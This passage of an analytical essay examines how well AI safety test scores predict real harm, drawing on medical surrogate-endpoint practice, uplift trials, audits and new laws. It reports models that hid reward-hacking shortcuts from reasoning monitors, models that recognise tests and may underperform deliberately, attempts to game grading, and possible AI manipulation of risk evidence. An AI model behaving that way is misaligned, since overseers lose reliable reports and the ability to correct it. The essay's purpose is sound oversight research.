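- **Causal:** the proxy and the outcome go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the outcome. CAST is the standard example.
- **Adversarial:** somebody, or some process, improves the proxy without delivering the outcome.

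Medicine offers little guidance on the adversarial case, in which the thing being tested adapts to the test. Drug companies choose their endpoints and can drop molecules that do badly on them, but a molecule doesn't adapt. AI training repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction improves its score, so a model can learn to score better without improving on what the test is meant to measure, even if nobody intends it to. The medical equivalent would be a pill that lowered the reading on a blood pressure monitor without lowering the patient's blood pressure.

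Developers can also train on a test without meaning to. *Open-World Evaluations* points out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that test questions often leak into training data. In one of its examples, a model that always guesses becomes more accurate on multiple-choice medical questions but worse at supporting clinical decisions.

Training on leaked test questions can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. If virology questions leak, the model scores too high and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the leaked prompts come from a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse those particular prompts, making the developer too confident that it is safe.

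### Google's accidental experiment

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, often with another model's help, so it serves as a safety proxy for what the model is doing. Among other things, they look for "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn the model a good mark without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests it can see but does nothing else useful.

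*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
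|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and it wrote about them less. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, but they had apparently become more common.

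As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. That is far less than 61%, so the model probably also used fewer telltale words for the shortcuts it still mentioned.

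Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Still, two small runs are a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect elsewhere. Google could count a shortcut the reasoning didn't mention only if it recognised the signs in the solution, so both percentages leave out any that were well hidden.

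The reasoning was never a perfect proxy, a problem Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had raised 18 months earlier. But the share of shortcuts it revealed fell from almost nine in ten at the start of Google's run to less than two in three by the end, so a validation study done at the start of training would have been out of date by the end.

In response, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the proxy out of training keeps it informative, which suggests that a published grade should state whether the developer trained on it. Even then, the same proxy may deserve more trust for one model than another. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

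Developers may eventually be able to predict this kind of damage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Before relying on a model's reasoning, a developer could use it to look for pressure towards shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention.

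The rate at which models take shortcuts also changes between generations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A rate measured on last year's models would therefore be a bad estimate for this year's. Google's experience is a reason to check whether the testers who find such an improvement examined the models' work or only what the models wrote about it.

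### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the two settings, in which case its score doesn't show how it will behave after release. Medicine has a similar problem with patients whose blood pressure rises in the clinic but is normal at home. Even an accurate clinic reading is a poor guide to their usual blood pressure.

More testing doesn't fix this. Random errors cancel out over thousands of prompts, but if the model recognises every prompt as a test, all the results are off in the same direction. They probably make the model look safer than it is, because it might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or do worse than it could in a test of dangerous skills.

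Noticing a test does no harm by itself, since a model can notice and still behave as it otherwise would. A developer therefore needs to know how often its model recognises tests and whether recognising them changes the model's behaviour.

AI companies now treat this as an ordinary part of testing. Google's October 2026 report includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses another AI model to judge how often Gemini seems aware of being in an evaluation. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model learns from example answers, strongly influences Gemini's safety behaviour, so a figure measured before that stage changes might not hold afterwards.

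A single rate of test awareness for "AI models" would mean little, because a model might recognise most of the artificial dilemmas in one test as tests and hardly any of the realistic coding tasks in another. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that claims about test awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is less reassuring if the model could tell what the tests were for.

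OpenAI's method of replaying the openings of real conversations should make a test harder to recognise. More importantly, OpenAI can compare the test's predictions with the model's behaviour after release, which would reveal any difference between the two that the graders could detect.

### Random audits

When a developer starts to rely on a proxy, it stops collecting the evidence that would show when the proxy has failed. Schultzberg explains this with the customer support agent. While the team runs an experiment on every change, it sees both the test score and what happened to customers. Once it adopts a rule, it releases changes with high scores, drops those with low scores, and experiments only on the ones in between. If high scores stop leading to solved problems, the remaining experiments can still give the same results as before.

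Medicine loses evidence in a similar way, because few of the drug uses that the FDA approves based on a surrogate endpoint are followed by a trial confirming that the surrogate predicted patient benefit.

Schultzberg's remedy is to run the experiment anyway on a random sample of the changes that would have skipped it. Random selection matters because a team that chose for itself might audit only the changes it doubted, or only those it expected to pass.

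In Schultzberg's example, about 14% of changes qualify for release on the test alone. Suppose a team makes 200 changes in a year, so that 28 qualify, and it audits a quarter of them, which is seven. The rule is meant to keep useless or harmful changes to at most one in ten. The team could decide to investigate if three or more of the seven fail. Assuming that each audit gives the right answer:

| True share of bad changes | Chance that three or more of seven audits fail |
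|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 77% |

With seven audits, the team would usually detect a collapse in the relationship but miss a moderate decline. It would need more audits, or several years' worth, to detect the decline.

AI safety thresholds create the same blind spot, but audits are harder to arrange. A developer can't release a dangerous model without safeguards to see what happens. But it could run an uplift trial on a randomly chosen model that its benchmark had cleared. Participants would use a version without safeguards in a controlled setting, as they did in Active Site's trial.

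The main obstacle is the small number of models, since one company might release only four major ones a year. If the 12 companies with safety frameworks each released four and pooled their audits, requiring a trial for one model in four would produce 12 trials a year. If each cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's trial did, the total would be about $23 million a year, which is small for the industry. Finding enough people to run the trials would probably be harder than paying for them.

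For common harms, a company can audit much more cheaply with live experiments on a small random share of users. Google's training run also shows the value of a second measurement that the first can't influence. Google found the silent shortcuts only because it could check the solutions as well as the reasoning.

### Could the relationship be stable anyway?

This may be too pessimistic. Models change quickly, but their abilities may rise together in a regular way, so that a score that predicted uplift in one generation would still predict it in the next.

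*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) offers some of the best evidence for this. Zhu analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026 that covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which was one model at one effort setting. Among the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark, all pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain these correlations, attributed 74.5% of the shared variation to a single factor. Although the models came from many developers, one could make a good guess at a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others.

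Part of this pattern arises because newer models do better on nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to just under 60%. So the pattern is weaker but still present among models of the same age, which is the comparison a developer often needs. The adjustment may overcorrect, because it also removes real progress.

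The bigger limitation is that Zhu compares test scores with other test scores. Benchmarks could keep predicting one another perfectly even as they all became worse at predicting what people can do with a model. When Google released Gemini 4, some users complained that it struggled in real work despite impressive scores. Google disagreed, according to Schoon (2026) in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*. A few complaints are weak evidence, but they concern the relationship between scores and real work, which Zhu's data don't cover.

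A stable relationship is also more plausible for skills than for behaviour. Knowledge of biology tends to come with other knowledge, and a developer has no obvious way to raise one benchmark score for long without raising related ones. Whether a model takes shortcuts or tries to persuade people depends much more on how the developer trained it, which is one reason persuasion tests agree so poorly with each other.

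Researchers could find out whether a particular proxy still predicts uplift when the model changes by fitting the relationship on older models, predicting the uplift from a newer one, and then running the trial. Suciu and colleagues checked their melanoma formula in much the same way. For biology, this would take laboratory trials on several generations of models, and Active Site's trial covers only models from mid-2025.

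## What would a workable grading scheme look like, and would it change decisions?

The proposal borrows NICE's rules for surrogate endpoints, but the same manual's guidance on diagnostic tests suits AI developers better. A surrogate endpoint shows what a treatment has done to a patient. A capability test, such as a set of virology questions, is closer to a diagnostic test because a developer uses the result to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

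NICE notes that most research on new diagnostic tests measures their accuracy, and that data on how testing affects patients' final outcomes are limited. Most of a test's benefit comes from treatment that doctors start, change or stop because of the result. When nobody has measured a test's effect on final outcomes, NICE asks for a linked-evidence model. The company specifies each link, such as those between diagnosis, treatment and outcome, then finds and reviews the data for it.

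The links would include what an AI developer does with the score. If a company would apply the same safeguards whatever its model scored, the test could not make anyone safer, even if it predicted uplift perfectly. The safeguards also have to work, and a virology test would not show whether they do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

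Diagnostic tests are also measured by their sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom they detect, and their specificity, the share of healthy people whom they clear. A developer that wants to place a model below a threshold mainly needs sensitivity, because its test has to catch nearly every dangerous model. A strong correlation between scores and uplift doesn't guarantee this, since one dangerous model could still score low. Lowering the score at which the developer acts would catch more dangerous models but also flag more safe ones.

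Medical researchers can often check a new test against a better one, such as a biopsy. At best, AI developers can check an evaluation against uplift trials, and there are too few of those to calculate the evaluation's sensitivity.

### Five entries for each link

A developer could fill in five entries for every link between a test score and harm:

- **Design.** The choices would be a randomised trial, another controlled experiment, an observational study, a stated mechanism, an opinion or nothing. This list separates mechanisms from opinions, and it has a place for Scale AI's virology experiment, in which ten people alternated between having AI and not having it.
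- **Result.** Did the study support the link, count against it or settle nothing?
- **Strength.** How large was the effect or association, how uncertain was it, and how small an effect could the study have detected?
- **Transfer.** Which models, tools and users did the researchers study, and has the developer trained on the test since?
- **Who did it.** Who paid for the study, who supplied the data and who could change the text?

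The last entry needs more detail than the word "independent". METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could have vetoed publication. But it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Readers who know the terms of each review can judge how much weight to give it.

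The entry may eventually have to cover AI as well. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of proof then.

### Do virology scores indicate uplift for novices?

Here is how the entries might look for the claim that a high virology score means a model gives novices substantial help:

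| Link | Design | Result | Strength | Transfer to current models | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score → good advice | Review of trial transcripts | Mixed: high-scoring models still gave wrong advice | No measure of association | Partial: 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes | SecureBio and RAND |
| Good advice → uplift at a desk | Controlled, not randomised | Supports the link | Large effect, ten people | Probably holds, since newer models are more capable | Scale AI and SecureBio |
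| Good advice → uplift in a laboratory | Randomised trial | Settles little | Could not exclude a doubling | Weak: mid-2025 models only | Active Site |
| Uplift → harm | Expert forecasts | Supports the link | Very wide disagreement | Not about any particular model | Forecasting Research Institute |

On the four-category ladder, virology scores could get the top grade because a randomised trial has been run. That grade would not show that the trial found no detectable uplift on its core tasks, or that it provides only one data point because it tested a mixed set of models. It would also leave out the large effect at a desk and the fact that the final link is opinion.

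Taking the lowest grade in the table instead would give virology scores a grade of "expert opinion". But almost every proxy for a catastrophe would get the same grade, because nobody has data on the last link, so readers could not use it to compare proxies. Publishing the whole table without an overall grade is better.

The table also shows which evidence a particular threshold needs. Anthropic's lower biology threshold depends on how much a model helps people with basic technical training, so the first three rows are relevant to whether a model has reached it. The last row matters for deciding how much trouble and expense the safeguards are worth.

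Misuse reports might one day provide observational evidence for that row. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Only one, a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities), involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

A grader would have to mark this evidence down heavily for confounding, even though it comes from real misuse. The company also said that it had put less stringent safeguards on its older models, according to a passage quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, so people may have misused those models because it was easier. The evidence is therefore weak support for the idea that more capable models are misused less, and that capability scores are a poor guide to danger.

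### Do task scores show that AI research is speeding up?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research needs a different chain of evidence, from scores on research tasks to the pace of AI progress. The first link has weakened because, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, so a more capable model could hardly score higher. METR's researchers found the same general problem. The full title of an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

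| Link | Design | Result | Strength | Transfer to current models | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task scores → research ability | Fixed tests | Settles little | Best tests saturated | Poor | Anthropic |
| Research ability → researchers' output | Randomised pilot | Supports the link: 1.8 times as fast with a newer model | One task | Good for the two models compared | METR |
| Output → pace of progress | Stated mechanism: a simple economic formula | Doubling the pace takes about four to nine times the labour | Depends on the formula | Unknown | Cotra |
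| Faster pace → AI is the cause | Trend data and judgement | Supports the link: about 80% of the speed-up | Substantial uncertainty | Good: data up to autumn 2026 | METR, with Anthropic's data |

A single grade would again mislead. The claim could get the top grade because METR's pilot is a randomised experiment, but the pilot measured how fast people improved one piece of training code. Estimating the pace of progress from that result depends on Cotra's simple formula.

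METR could partly avoid this chain by measuring the pace of progress directly with AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. That is a sensible way to decide whether progress has accelerated, but it is much less useful for validating task scores, because the proxy (task scores) and the outcome (pace of progress) would then both be based on test results. If models became better at tests without becoming better at research, both measures would rise together, and task scores would appear to be an excellent proxy. The "strength" entry for such a study should therefore record whether the proxy and the outcome share any data.

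Comparing the two tables also shows where research funding would help most. For virology scores, researchers need to repeat the same laboratory trial on several generations of models. For AI research, they need a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks, which another randomised trial of programmers would not supply.

### Three other ways to judge the evidence

**A rubric for whole frameworks.** *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. The credibility criterion has three indicators: whether there are clear causal pathways from the framework to lower risk, whether empirical evidence supports those pathways, and whether relevant experts find them credible. The paper treats expert agreement as a weaker indicator than empirical evidence,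 partly because experts might be biased.

This rubric improves on the four-category ladder in one way, by distinguishing a causal pathway from an expert's opinion. Alaga and colleagues also advise against a single overall score because it would lose important nuances. But each framework still gets only one credibility grade, which covers its threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. A developer with good evidence for its cyber test and none for its biology test would get the same letter for both. Link-by-link entries would give graders something specific to base that letter on.

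SaferAI, a research group, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54%. However, SaferAI checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well for promising to run a virology test even if the test predicted nothing.

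**A number for confidence.** Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They took a small piece of an argument about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to be true. If the components are independent, one multiplies their probabilities:

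overall confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇

To be 95% confident overall, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% in each, overall confidence would be only 48%. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for components that depend on judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more components.

A safety argument can also rest on several independent reasons instead of a single chain. If a developer had two independent reasons to think a model safe, each with a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 99%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such diverse arguments might help. But this calculation holds only if the reasons are independent, and a model that deliberately hid its abilities could make several of them fail at once.

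Readers can't tell where these percentages came from, and the entries would help. If a developer claims 99.3% confidence in a link and the design entry is "opinion", readers have good reason to doubt the figure. The same applies to the paper's own idea of having language models play the experts in a structured survey, because the estimates would be easier to reproduce but would still be opinions.

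Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They argue that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. One assumption they list is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy task cannot succeed at the dangerous one. This requires near-perfect sensitivity, which is a stricter standard than a good correlation.

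They concede that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well. Taken literally, their rule would stop much of today's frontier development. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator who didn't would need a category between "justified" and "not justified". Grading the links would allow intermediate consequences, such as stronger safeguards or a narrower release. But it would also make it easier for a regulator to avoid ever deciding that the evidence is inadequate, which a two-outcome rule does not allow.

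Of the three, *Declare and Justify* fits best with grading. Developers would list the links, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, and would have to justify them using the five entries.

### Which way should a low grade push?

People could draw opposite conclusions from a low evidence grade. If the evidence that virology scores predict uplift is weak, a developer might discount a high score and release the model as usual. A critic might reply that a low score is weak evidence of safety, so the developer should assume the worst.

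The effect of a low evidence grade should depend on how the developer uses the proxy. If the developer relies on a low score to justify weaker safeguards, a low grade should count against that justification. If a high score raises an alarm, a low grade makes the alarm less certain but doesn't show that the model is safe. If developers could dismiss bad results as unproven, they would benefit from never validating their tests.

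Anthropic applied a rule of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, a model needed the higher level of protection, called ASL-3, if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic adopted the protections without having determined whether Opus 4 needed them. It later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training, because the model had done better on its evaluations.

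The precaution had drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers that checked conversations in real time, which took somewhat more computing power and could occasionally block legitimate questions. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. But the classifiers targeted only long, detailed help with weapons and were not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

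If Anthropic had instead needed top-grade evidence, in this case a randomised trial, before taking precautions, the model would have gone without the stronger safeguards for most of a year, and perhaps indefinitely. Active Site's trial participants started work a month after the model's release, and the results appeared about nine months after it. Even those results would not have settled the question, because they could not exclude a doubling of novices' success.

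Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, works differently. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve the protections it adopted in 2025. It also recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. This recommendation still puts the burden of proof in biology on the developer, but Anthropic says it cannot guarantee to follow it alone.

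Anthropic's other thresholds differ in how much certainty they require. The threshold for misaligned AI systems applies as soon as it is plausible that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met only if it determines that one of the conditions holds. It can base this on what it expects, but being unable to rule a condition out isn't enough. This difference matters because ruling the threshold out was already getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automated research threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

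Biology may be heading the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, it said in a passage quoted by WDBO, "the evidence is no longer certain". If a developer's evidence gets weaker with each generation of models, a scheme that treats low grades as a reason to relax safeguards would loosen them just as the models became more dangerous.

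### When would better evidence change the decision?

NICE has two tools for checking whether uncertainty could change a decision. The first is the chance that the committee would decide differently if it knew a treatment's true cost-effectiveness. The second is the "switching value", the value at which an uncertain number would change the decision. If the switching value is well outside the plausible range, better evidence about that number wouldn't affect the decision.

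An AI developer could do the same calculation. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and C the cost of adding safeguards to a safe one. Adding them makes sense if

p × M > (1 − p) × C,

so the switching value is C ÷ (C + M). Suppose, hypothetically, that missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. The developer should then act if p is above about 1%. If its proxy is so weak that p could be anywhere between 5% and 50%, it should add the safeguards in either case. A better-validated proxy would be worth having only if it could bring p below 1%.

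The result is different for a precaution that causes large losses. If the losses from a long halt to development would be a fifth as large as the harm it might prevent, the switching value is about 17%, in the middle of the plausible range. The quality of the evidence then matters a great deal, because the developer should stop if the true probability is near 50% and continue if it is near 5%.

These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about how to compare the downsides. Judging from this example, though, grading would probably rarely change decisions about light, narrow safeguards like those for Opus 4. It is more likely to matter when a precaution is burdensome, or when a developer wants to remove safeguards or announce that its model has crossed no threshold.

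Recent decisions fit this fairly well. OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and a low grade for its tests would only have strengthened that argument. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), a precaution that does not require a validated proxy.

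Anthropic's August claim that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two is a better candidate for a case where grading could have changed a decision. A table of links would have shown that the figure was very close to the threshold and depended heavily on judgement. Anthropic's policy requires external review only when a model has crossed that threshold, so a more candid account could have changed what the company had to do next, as well as what readers believed.

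### Who would fill in the grades, and what would follow?

Developers know most about their own tests, so they would have to write the first draft, but they shouldn't decide the final version. For their own rubric, Alaga and colleagues suggest surveys of outside researchers, Delphi studies (in which experts give grades, discuss them and revise them) and audits. For virology scores, a survey might be enough, since most of the relevant studies are public. For AI research, only auditors with confidential access could check the entries, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

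Finding suitable auditors would be difficult. Anthropic wants reviewers who don't depend entirely on AI developers for their income and reputation, but it admits that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this work. It also plans to commission a separate third-party review about once a year, which will check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures but not whether its conclusions about risk are right.

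Outside criticism can improve a company's account of its evidence, as it did with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. After METR criticised the report's section on automated research, it wrote a second review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it expected the public report to be updated to match. This doesn't show that Anthropic would have made a different decision about the model.

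A grade is more likely to affect decisions if it has consequences. German authorities let companies present results from unvalidated surrogates but don't accept them as proof, and this rule would translate well to AI. A developer could still report a low score on an unvalidated test, but could not use that score as its only reason for weaker safeguards. It would also need other evidence, such as a positive control, an uplift trial or proof that the safeguards work. The rule would never require anyone to wait for a trial before taking a precaution.

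### What the new laws would add

Governments are already turning voluntary frameworks into legal documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter also asks for rigorous evaluations, which should, among other things, be reproducible and have external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.

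External validity is the closest these laws come to addressing the same question as grading. It covers the link from a test score to what a model does in the world, but not the links from there to uplift and harm, which need evidence about people. The AI Office could ask companies to report external validity using the five entries, so that it could compare their evidence.

American states have concentrated on requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within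 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

The incident reports could eventually provide evidence about the last links in the chain, where there is now little except opinion. They would be most useful if each one recorded the exact model, its test scores and its safeguards, so that researchers could account for differences in how well developers protect their models.

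Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also encourages them to make vague promises, because a promise to "consider relevant evidence" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run an uplift trial before every release. SaferAI found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Asking companies to commit to a high grade would probably make this worse. A legal duty to disclose the grade, whatever it is, would not penalise the companies that promise most.

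Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company ran the tests it promised, the company could pass every year with a test that predicts nothing. With a table of links, auditors could also check whether each study exists, whether the company has described it accurately and whether it applies to the current model.

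### Is it worth doing?

The best argument for grading is that it would expose gaps in the evidence that are now hard to see. A reader who wants to know why a developer trusts a test has to search through system cards and risk reports, and Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages. If every company filled in the same entries, a reader could see within minutes that nobody has plotted virology scores against laboratory uplift across several generations of models. Companies that use similar tests would find the same entry blank, which would give them a reason to share the cost of a trial.

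Critics are right that grades can create false precision. Two careful graders could disagree about whether a 2025 trial transfers to a 2026 model, and a table of grades would not show that disagreement. Publishing the reason for each entry, as GRADE does, would help. So would leaving out an overall grade, though journalists and company spokespeople will be tempted to invent one.

Box-ticking is a more serious danger. Most of the expert forms in Wheaton and Bujkiewicz's review had no answer to NICE's standard question about surrogates, and developers under pressure to release a model could fill in their tables just as carelessly. The German-style rule would give them a reason to take the entries seriously, because they could not use the test if an entry were blank or implausible.

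That rule would also make a good grade valuable, and some developers would look for an easy way to get one. They could give ten volunteers a simple task, assign half of them to use AI and call it a randomised trial. Such a small trial would also help a developer that wants to show no uplift, because smaller trials are more likely to miss a real effect.

The "strength" entry is the main defence against this. A developer should have to state how likely its trial was to detect an uplift large enough to matter, and register the trial in advance so it cannot quietly drop an alarming result. Even Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success. A trial with ten people would be far less sensitive, and a regulator could refuse to count it as evidence of safety.
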